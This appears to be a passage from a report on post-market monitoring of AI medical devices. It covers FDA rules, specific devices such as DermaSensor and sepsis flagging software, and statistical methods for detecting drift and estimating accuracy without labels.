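A manufacturer can't meet this duty without labels, because the regulation requires it to compare the software's output with "ground truth" and justify how it determined that truth. In July 2022, the FDA's outside advisers generally favoured examining tissue under a microscope, though some would have accepted a consensus of experts for certain benign lesions. Showing that the device improves physicians' accuracy is even harder, because the study would need to record what physicians concluded without the device, which ordinary medical records don't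 show.

Several of these advisers worried that accuracy would drift in real use, and most thought the FDA needed more information before it could write adequate special controls. The FDA replied that MelaFind and Nevisense have fixed algorithms, which don't change as they analyze more lesions. This only partly answers the concern, because a fixed algorithm can still become less accurate when the patients or the people using it change. The agency accepted that the accuracy of physicians using the device may change over time, and it added the post-market requirement partly in response to the panel. Even so, the wording suggests a study of enrolled patients that eventually ends, so a device could pass it and become less accurate two years later.

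DermaSensor, a handheld device for physicians who are not dermatologists, shows why the FDA might want outcome labels collected after a device goes on sale. It shines light on a lesion and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The FDA authorised it through a De Novo request in January 2024. According to the agency's review summary, as reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the main study covered 1,579 lesions from 1,005 people. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%, compared with 83.0% and 54.2% for primary-care physicians assessing the same lesions.

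There was little evidence on how well the device worked for people with darker skin. The study included only 12 melanomas (counting highly atypical moles) in the three darkest of six skin types. The device caught 10 of them and the physicians caught 8. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity runs from about 52% to 98%. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it said the company would have to test the device further after sale in groups representative of the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

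That testing also needs labels, which will be slow to collect. A new study that found such melanomas at the same rate would need about 4,200 participants to find 50. Labels may also be missing in routine use, because a patient whose lesion gets a "Monitor" result may not have a biopsy, and a missed melanoma can then stay hidden until it grows. According to the FDA's summary, false negatives would count as adverse events in real use, but a physician has to discover the cancer before anyone can report it.

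### Sepsis software and the limits of a clearance

The regulation for sepsis software, 21 CFR 880.6316, dates from the De Novo authorisation of Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024. The second product under it, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, received 510(k) clearance (K250680) on 30 April 2026. The device continuously analyses electronic health records and flags patients who appear to have sepsis or to be at high risk of developing it within 24 hours.

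The company tested the software on past records of 7,732 hospital stays. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* gives the main result as a positive percent agreement of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). Positive percent agreement is calculated like sensitivity, and the term is commonly used when the reference standard is imperfect. The company had aimed for a lower bound above 80%. The device missed that target, but the FDA cleared it anyway. The interval is wide because only about 3% of the stays, roughly 230, involved sepsis. Of the individual flags, 11.7% were correct.

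A result like this would be a good reason to check the device again after sale. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training courses, reports that the clearance made post-market performance surveillance a formal requirement, but the clearance letter does not support this. The FDA (2026) lists adverse event reporting, the quality system rules and other general duties in the letter, and notes that class II devices may be subject to additional controls, but does not order a study. Any duty to monitor performance would have to come from the special controls in the sepsis regulation, so AI CERTs' claim remains unconfirmed.

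Measuring the software's sensitivity in the field would require labels, and no single test settles whether a patient had sepsis. Bayesian Health used computer-assisted labeling with physician review. For the earlier product, Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* lists two AUROC values based on labels from three physicians. The AUROC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. It was 0.81 when a majority vote decided the label and 0.84 under a rule based on unanimity. The software was the same, so changing the labeling rule between years of monitoring could make performance appear to change when it had not.

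### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that finds a problem may want to retrain its software, but a significant change normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

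The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the haemorrhage detector might propose to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 90% on 500 recent haemorrhages, with no loss of specificity, before the company releases it. A change outside the plan would need the usual review.

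Such a plan depends on two kinds of monitoring. The manufacturer needs some sign that the current version has a problem or that conditions have changed, and it needs recent labeled cases to show that the new version is better. Testing each version on the same old scans would show whether retraining had broken something, but not whether the software worked on scanners that hospitals had bought since those scans were taken.

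These plans are voluntary, so they create no general duty to monitor. An FDA database entry shows that the Bayesian sepsis device has no such plan. But the law lets the FDA attach conditions to a plan, including performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify the FDA if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A manufacturer that wants faster updates may therefore accept more monitoring.

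### What a monitoring plan should contain

The FDA's most complete advice on monitoring is in the January 2025 draft guidance. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it for completion in fiscal year 2027.

The FDA gives two reasons why users may not notice a decline in performance. In a highly automated process, few people look at the output. When software predicts something that happens later, one clinician may see the prediction and another may see the outcome.

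The draft suggests that a monitoring plan include:

- methods for detecting changes in performance and assessing what they mean for safety and effectiveness
- checks on possible causes, such as changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data or the behaviour of users
- checks for corrupted data, such as missing values, duplicate records or data in the wrong format
- software processes that allow monitoring where customers use the device
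- a plan for making updates and corrections promptly
- procedures for telling users about the results

The company could monitor the haemorrhage detector by tracking the share of scans flagged at each hospital, checking for missing images and reviewing some radiology reports. If the flag rate doubled after a hospital replaced its scanner, the company would investigate, correct the software if necessary and warn the hospital.

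The draft is much less demanding about evidence collected after sale than before it. It calls for a reference standard, a justified sample size, confidence intervals and subgroup results in validation studies, but the section on monitoring includes none of these requirements. A manufacturer could submit a plan full of checks on inputs and outputs, with little about how it would obtain correct answers. The first item on the list does mention changes in performance, which are difficult to assess without labels, but the draft does not specify a method.

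Under the FDA's draft guidance, manufacturers can largely choose whether to offer monitoring as a way to control risk, and those that do should describe it in their application. The FDA may then make monitoring a special control for a De Novo request, or a condition of approval for premarket approval. The final guidance could add detail, but it still wouldn't bind manufacturers by itself.

### The 2025 request for comment

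In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how organisations measure AI devices in practice. It wanted methods already in use at scale in clinical settings, and grouped its questions under six headings:

1. *Performance metrics and indicators*: what people measure, how they weigh different measures and over what period.
2. *Evaluation methods and infrastructure*: which tools they use, and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review.
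3. *Data sources and quality*: whether they use health records, device logs or reports from patients, and how they deal with gaps.
4. *Triggers and responses*: what prompts a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline.
5. *Human–AI interaction*: how patterns of use affect performance, and which training or design features help.
6. *Other considerations*: barriers, incentives, privacy and best practices.

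The FDA did not directly ask how respondents determine the correct answer for a case, although its questions on expert review and data sources come close. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

Commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring. Medical groups said manufacturers should, while device companies pointed to existing controls. The companies are right that complaint handling and adverse event reporting already apply to AI, but these can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

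The American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to limit any new measurement standards to AI-enabled medical devices, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for managers of medical equipment. This would exclude administrative tools and decision-support software that the law doesn't treat as devices. The association argued that monitoring low-risk tools could divert attention from those used in diagnosis and treatment, and that monitoring shouldn't be too burdensome. This position is hard to reconcile with its call for vendors to do more, because vendors would need outcome data that hospitals hold.

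### Generative AI and the 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Generative AI produces text or other content, and it can accept almost any question and give different answers to the same one. Few such products have reached the FDA. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, though Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a product with a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

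The FDA's proposed approach resembles how doctors are assessed. A device would first undergo standardised tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. Its developer would then confirm the results with real or simulated patients, and checks would continue after sale. Innolitics describes three main options for those later checks.

*Repeated benchmarking* means giving the device the same kinds of test again and comparing its scores with the thresholds set before sale. This is useful when a device depends on another company's language model, because the model may change without the device maker's knowledge. The test cases have known answers, so the method doesn't need labels from the field, but it can miss problems that arise only with current patients. For example, a medical chatbot could keep its benchmark score while failing more often on questions about a new drug that the test doesn't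 cover.

In *clinician review of samples*, independent clinicians examine some of the device's real inputs and outputs. This option creates labels for field cases if the clinicians judge whether each answer was correct and the sample is representative. But clinicians who see only the conversation may not know that the patient left out an important symptom or became seriously ill the next day. According to RAPS, members of an FDA advisory committee made a related suggestion in November 2024, proposing periodic internal reviews of chat transcripts, reporting of errors to the manufacturer and a central database of errors.

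*Drift monitoring* looks for changes that might reduce performance. It can cover every case, but without labels it may not show whether the answers got worse.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. It seems open to using language models as judges in tests before sale, but says its expectations about independence would still apply. Innolitics suggests having humans label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then using them to train a model that labels later ones. This could save a great deal of money, but someone would have to check the labeling model's accuracy too, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the device.

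### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before sale

The FDA's most consequential question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for more monitoring later. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, and can cost a small company so much that the product never reaches the market, while monitoring covers actual use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm has argued for this exchange since an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, and planned to file a comment.

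This argument is persuasive for rare problems. No affordable study before sale will include every unusual patient, and a device used in hundreds of hospitals will soon be used on many of them. But patients face the uncertainty while the company collects the evidence. Monitoring can also replace an earlier study only if it measures what that study would have measured.

The sepsis software shows how much labeling this can take. Its test included about 230 stays with sepsis, for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the test had included only 60, the margin would have been about 10 points, and the company would have needed another 170 confirmed cases after sale to make up the difference. At a prevalence of 3%, finding those cases would take a random sample of about 5,700 hospital stays, each reviewed for sepsis. Monitoring the flag rate instead would not reduce the margin of error.

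Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. If the FDA authorised a device relying on future monitoring, it would need to know who had to provide the data and what would happen if they didn't. A sensible rule would set a deadline for the labeled results and restrict sales if the manufacturer missed it.

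The paper changes no current duty, and the FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal power to adopt the approaches in it. The agency invited comments until 19 October 2026. Covington says formal policy could take months or years, noting that guidance on earlier forms of AI came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

### How the FDA's duties compare with the EU's

| | EU AI Act | FDA |
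|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Every provider of a high-risk system, once the duties begin. Deployers monitor use and inform the provider where relevant. | Every manufacturer handles complaints and reports. Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries. Only some manufacturers must study performance. |
| On what data | Relevant performance data, which the provider must actively collect throughout the system's life | Complaints, feedback and reported events. Where the FDA requires a study, the data set out in its protocol. |
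| What triggers action | Collection is continuous. Corrective action follows if the provider has reason to think the system no longer conforms. Serious incidents require a report. | A death, serious injury, reportable malfunction, or correction made to reduce a health risk. For some devices, an FDA order or special control. |

Suppose the haemorrhage detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in both markets, and radiologists catch every additional haemorrhage it misses before anyone is harmed. In the United States, the manufacturer has no general duty to look for the decline and may never learn of it if no hospital complains. In the EU, from August 2028, a provider covered by the Act will have to collect data that could reveal the decline.

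For the few devices that the FDA singles out, its requirements can be more exact than those in Article 72 of the EU AI Act. The special controls for melanoma devices require a reference standard, a sensitivity target and a study protocol, none of which Article 72 specifies. The FDA can, however, waive the study after sale or accept a reason for lower sensitivity.

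## Watching for changes in inputs and outputs

The cheapest way to monitor a system without labels is to compare its recent inputs and outputs with those from an earlier period. Guan and colleagues write the rule for raising an alarm as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where P_ref and P_cur are the distributions of the data in the reference period and the current one, δ is a statistic that measures how far apart they are, and ε is the alarm threshold. Someone has to choose the reference period, the features to compare, the statistic and the threshold.

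### Choosing the reference period and the features

A provider can compare each month with a fixed period, such as the first three months after installation, or with a moving one, such as the previous month. Slow changes eventually become visible against a fixed reference, but a moving one can miss them because each month may look much like the last, even if the data have changed a great deal over two years. The pre-sale validation set is often a poor reference because it may contain several times as many haemorrhages as routine work, which would set off an alarm on the first day.

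Monitoring systems must also keep raw data long enough for someone to analyze it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, could report drift results for only one of its two sites. The system kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other site's data too late.

Some features come with the scan, such as the scanner model, the number of images and the patient's age, and others are outputs, such as scores and flags. The images themselves are harder to compare. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FDA scientists, found that simple measures such as average brightness could not separate chest X-rays from other types of medical image. Researchers therefore usually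 use a neural network to reduce each image to a list of numbers, often several hundred, that describe its content.

A provider should also look at each hospital separately, because a large change at one hospital can be hard to see in the total. Suppose 20 hospitals each send 500 head scans a month, and a new scanner at one hospital doubles the flags there from 70 to 140. The total rises from 1,400 to 1,470. Random variation in the total typically has a size (standard deviation) of about 35 flags, so this is a rise of two standard deviations. At the hospital itself, the standard deviation is about 8 flags, so the same rise is nine standard deviations and easy to detect.

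### Measuring the difference

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into categories, such as ten bands of credit score, and calculate

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j),

where p_j is the share of current cases in category j and q_j is the share in the reference period. If the shares are identical, the PSI is zero. A 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis introduced the usual thresholds: no action below 0.10, investigation between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25.

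*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) points out that these thresholds ignore the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1) / n, where B is the number of categories and n is the number of current cases. With ten categories, that is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0009 for 10,000. In the paper's simulations with ten categories and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases, but almost never in samples of 200.

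In large samples, the usual PSI thresholds can miss a serious failure. Suppose the haemorrhage detector missed every haemorrhage but still raised its 950 false flags. The share of scans flagged would fall from 14% to 9.5%, but the PSI for flagged and unflagged scans would be only 0.02, far below the usual threshold for investigating.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no categories. Its statistic is

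D = max |F_ref(s) − F_cur(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of cases with a score of s or less, and the maximum is over all values of s. For two samples of 10,000 scans, D exceeds about 0.019 only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and only the 50 newly missed scans had different scores, D would change by at most 0.005.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. For images, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as an effective option. MMD transforms the features of the old and new images so that differences in spread and shape also affect the averages, then measures the gap between the two sets of averages. To see whether that gap could be due to chance, a program shuffles all the images into two random groups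 many times and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old scans from new ones, using only their dates as labels. The provider must first remove giveaways such as dates printed on the images. It then trains the classifier on some of the scans and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier's AUROC (here, the chance that it scores a new scan above an old one) will be close to 0.5. If a hospital has bought a scanner that produces grainier images, the classifier can learn to recognise the grain, and the AUROC rises. Engineers can then look at the scans with the highest scores, which may all come from one machine.

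### A fall in sensitivity barely moves the flag rate

In the running example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% has almost the same effect on the number of flags as a small, harmless fall in prevalence:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at authorisation | 450 | 950 | 14.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 400 | 950 | 13.5% |
| Prevalence falls from 5% to about 4.4% | 394 | 956 | 13.5% |

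One month of data can't reliably show that either change has happened. With 10,000 scans and a true flag rate of 14%, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 10,000), or 0.35 percentage points. The rate will be between 13.3% and 14.7% in about 95% of months, so 13.5% is unremarkable. An alarm for rates outside that range would detect the fall in sensitivity in only about 30% of months. The alarm would perform worse if the reference were also a single month of 10,000 scans, because the reference would have random error too.

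Even a million scans would show only that the flag rate had fallen to 13.5%, not why, because that rate fits both explanations. A change in the mix of patients could also lower the rate. At the prevalences that Fang and colleagues reported from Stanford, the software would flag 34% of emergency scans and 14% of outpatient scans. If 250 of the 10,000 scans came from outpatients instead of emergency patients, the software would flag 50 fewer scans.

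A provider can adjust for some of this harmless variation. The FAMOS researchers tracked how often chest X-ray software reported each finding and adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they note that this may not account for every difference between patients. The haemorrhage detector's provider could calculate a separate flag rate for emergency scans, but a real change in prevalence among emergency patients would still look like a change in sensitivity.

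### Alarm thresholds and false alarms

Factories have long used control charts to monitor production. These charts plot a measurement over time with limits around its normal range, often three standard deviations either side of the average. For the haemorrhage detector, those limits would be 13.0% and 15.0%, and a value outside them would trigger an alarm. After the fall in sensitivity, the first alarm would take about 18 months on average.

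A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart responds faster to small, lasting changes because it adds up deviations over time. To detect a fall, the provider updates a running total each month:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + μ − x_t − k).

Here μ is the normal rate, x_t is this month's rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h. Zamzmi and colleagues give half a standard deviation as a common value for k and four standard deviations for h. With those values, a flag rate of exactly 13.5% every month would trigger an alarm in the fifth month, by which time the software would have missed 250 additional haemorrhages. A matching chart would detect rises. With only random variation, the two charts together would raise a false alarm about once in 14 years. But the harmless fall in prevalence would also trigger the first chart's alarm in the fifth month.

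A provider that runs many checks will get more false alarms. Suppose it tests five features at each of 20 hospitals every month, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. It should expect five false alarms a month even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. At a hospital with 500 scans a month, the flag rate would then have to fall from 14% to about 8.6% to trigger an alarm. If the software missed every haemorrhage there, the expected flag rate would be 9.5%, and the alarm would go off in only about one month in four.

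Dolin and colleagues suggest less strict methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These methods catch more real changes, but someone still has to investigate the remaining false alarms.

Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census data with 14 features and no drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, reports the average number of days with a false alarm:

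| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The best choice also depends on what each method misses. When Singh added up to 20 years to the ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD at its default settings almost never. The study was small and used tabular data, and changing a single feature favours the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is applied to each feature separately. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it.

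Very large samples have the opposite problem to small ones, because tests pick up trivial differences. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, found statistically significant differences between most of the years of US cancer registry data they compared, even though the differences were small. Potgieter and colleagues would instead test whether any category's share has changed by more than a tolerance set in advance. That makes sense for a bank's mix of borrowers, but for the haemorrhage detector, a tolerance of even one percentage point in the flag rate would miss the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

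An alarm threshold that works for one group of patients may not work for another. In *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing system for clinical risk models, a CUSUM monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In a separate validation cohort, the highest threshold eliminated false alarms but increased the average detection delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods.

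If too many alarms are false, staff may start to ignore them all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) used control charts to compare AI-drawn radiotherapy outlines with clinicians' versions at a Dutch hospital. The charts identified 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one gradual drift in six months, or about four signals a week for one department. Staff could check each of these signals against the clinicians' outlines. Without labels, staff may investigate an alarm for days and still not know whether the software has become less accurate.

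### Experiments on clinical data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on a real change, the COVID-19 pandemic, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the two. A detector that applied MMD to both image features and model outputs raised an alarm, after a delay, for both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave. Over the same period, the model's AUROC for detecting 14 abnormalities hardly changed.

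The researchers present this as a success because the detector found a change that performance figures had missed. For someone monitoring the software's accuracy, though, the detector raised an alarm when there was no measurable decline. Performance may still have declined despite the stable AUROC, which is an average over 14 findings and can hide a decline in one of them. The pandemic could also have affected the labels, which a program had extracted from radiology reports.

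Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each group, their detector flagged the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. For male patients they had to replace 40%, and with only 500 images the detector never flagged the change. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays. The researchers also did not correct for multiple tests, so a practical version with fewer false alarms would be less sensitive.

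Some alarms coincided with worse predictions in a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Using only the model's outputs, their detector found shifts at one hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart-damage test. It also found none for the pandemic as a whole, although a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020.

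*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether alarms indicate harm. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them, and ran two existing models on the results. Monitoring the models' internal image features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for monitoring their outputs. The researchers then made six changes to the internal features that left every output, and therefore the models' accuracy, the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six.

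The size of the change in image features was also a poor guide to how much the predicted probabilities had worsened, doing no better than assuming average harm every time. Using the change in the average predicted probability roughly halved the error. But when Badea and colleagues measured harm by AUROC instead, the average probability did worse than assuming average harm, and one of the feature measures did best. Both models were weak on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better models gave the same result for changes that did not alter the outputs. No single drift measure can therefore substitute for accuracy in general.

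### What drift checks can establish

Drift checks work well for large changes that are visible in the data. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital sending 100 images a day to software designed for CT images in one orientation. When they raised the share of images in the wrong orientation from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, a CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later. The same approach could reveal a broken data feed or show that the software is being used on patients it wasn't intended for. When the researchers added children's chest X-rays to a stream of adult ones, the chart raised an alarm within a day, though it had also raised some false alarms before the change. The alarm could not show that age was the cause, because the children's images might also have been taken in a different place or way.

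A simple output check helped researchers adjust Google's breast-screening software before follow-up results were available. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running the software at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. The researchers tracked the recall rate, the share of women the software would have called back for more tests. After about two weeks, it was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team adjusted the software's threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

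The team had set the original threshold on data from about 2016, seven years before the trial. A change of scanner was one likely reason for the high recall rates, since in the older data the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Human readers had seen the same women, so a rise in cancer alone would probably have increased their recall rate too. Later results showed that the software still ranked cases as well as before, so adjusting the threshold was a reasonable response. The gap was large, but Kelly and colleagues warn that wide weekly variation makes smaller drifts hard to detect.

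The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because comparing inputs and outputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift, such as a new rule on which small bleeds count as a haemorrhage, no matter how many scans the comparison includes.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a provider that collects labels only after an alarm will miss declines in performance that don't trigger one, so it should also label some cases on a fixed schedule.

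## Estimating accuracy without labels

Drift checks can show that something has changed, but not how often the system is now wrong. Label-free performance estimation is an attempt to infer that error rate from the system's inputs and outputs alone. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same since the provider last had labels. Unlabeled data can sometimes refute this assumption but can never confirm it.

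### Why unlabeled data do not determine accuracy

Suppose the haemorrhage detector leaves 8,600 scans unflagged each month, and 100 of them show a faint bright spot. The spot could be a harmless calcium deposit or a small bleed, which look identical on a scan in this example. In world A, all 100 spots are calcium. In world B, patients have started taking a new blood thinner, and all 100 are bleeds. The scans, scores and flags are the same in both worlds.

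| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Haemorrhages flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Haemorrhages missed | 50 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |

A method that uses only the scans, the outputs and old labeled cases must produce the same accuracy estimate in both worlds, because its data are the same in both. An estimate of 90% is 15 points too high in world B, and an estimate of 82.5%, halfway between the two true values, is off by 7.5 points in each world. Collecting more scans doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

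Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They considered an analyst who knows exactly how inputs and correct answers were distributed in the old data and how inputs are distributed in the new data, which is unrealistic. Even this analyst can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the new P(Y | X), the chance of each correct answer given the input. If two possibilities remain, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

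### Prevalence from the flag rate

The simplest assumption is that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed and only prevalence has. The share of scans flagged is then

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). Suppose the share of head scans flagged rises from 14% to 18%. With sensitivity and specificity at 90%, the estimated prevalence of haemorrhage is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. Of 10,000 scans, 1,000 would have a haemorrhage, and the software would flag 900 of them, along with 900 of the 9,000 without one. Its positive predictive value would have risen from 32% to 50%.

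If the provider knew sensitivity and specificity exactly, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence would run from 9.1% to 10.9%. In practice, the provider estimates both from a test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. If the test included 200 scans with haemorrhages and 400 without, the interval widens to 6.5% to 13.5%, and the positive predictive value could be from about 33% to 67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so extra field scans would barely reduce it.

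Edwards and colleagues show how imprecise the corrected estimate can be when the validation sample is small. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation data included only 32 people without HIV. The correction reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

A wrong assumption can do more damage than a small test. At least three different changes could explain why the haemorrhage detector now flags 18% of scans:

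| What changed | Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Haemorrhages missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients have haemorrhages; sensitivity and specificity are the same | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| Hospitals send more scans of the kind that the software flags; the chance of haemorrhage among flagged and unflagged scans is the same | 6.3% | 32% | 48 |
| Specificity has fallen to 85.8% | 5% | 25% | 50 |

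The first row is label shift and the second is covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that no method can be right under both kinds of shift.

The first row's assumption would have been badly wrong for the haemorrhage detector CINA v1.0, which flagged about 9.7% of the US veterans' scans. With the sensitivity and specificity from its validation study, the formula gives a prevalence of 8.1% and a positive predictive value of 76%. Based on the radiologists' reports, the prevalence was 2.7% and the positive predictive value was 21%.

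The method also can't detect a fall in sensitivity, because sensitivity is one of its inputs. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the lower flag rate would produce a lower estimate of prevalence, and the formula would give 44 missed haemorrhages a month instead of the real 100.

The formula occasionally gives an impossible answer, such as a negative prevalence. In a large enough sample, a negative prevalence means that the assumed sensitivity or specificity no longer applies. For example, if the detector missed every haemorrhage, it would flag 9.5% of scans, and the estimated prevalence would be −0.6%.

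### The software's own confidence

If the software gives each case a probability, the provider can use those probabilities to estimate how many outputs are right. This is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). Take four scans and software that flags any scan with a probability of at least 50%:

| Scan | Probability of haemorrhage | Flagged | Chance that the output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
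| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | No | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | No | 0.9 |

The estimated accuracy is the average of the last column, 3.1 / 4, or 78%. Writing s_i for the probability of haemorrhage in scan i, the other measures come from two sums:

expected correct flags = Σ s_i over flagged scans = 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5

expected misses = Σ s_i over unflagged scans = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

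The estimated sensitivity is therefore 1.5 / 1.9, or 79%, and the estimated positive predictive value is 1.5 / 2, or 75%.

This works if the probabilities are calibrated. The average probability among flagged scans, for instance, then equals the share that show a haemorrhage. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which concerns classifiers that screen for unsafe content, gives the proof separately for each predicted class. The probabilities must be calibrated on *current* data, so a provider that calibrated them on last year's labels can't assume they are still calibrated after a shift in the data.

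*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under this condition and converges on the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. The paper also derives confidence intervals. In simulations with 100 to 500 predictions at a time, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, even after overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. But the researchers generated the correct answers from the confidence scores, so the scores were calibrated by design. Two of the four authors work at NannyML, which makes monitoring software that uses CBPE. NannyML's documentation describes the estimate as unbiased "given the assumptions are met".

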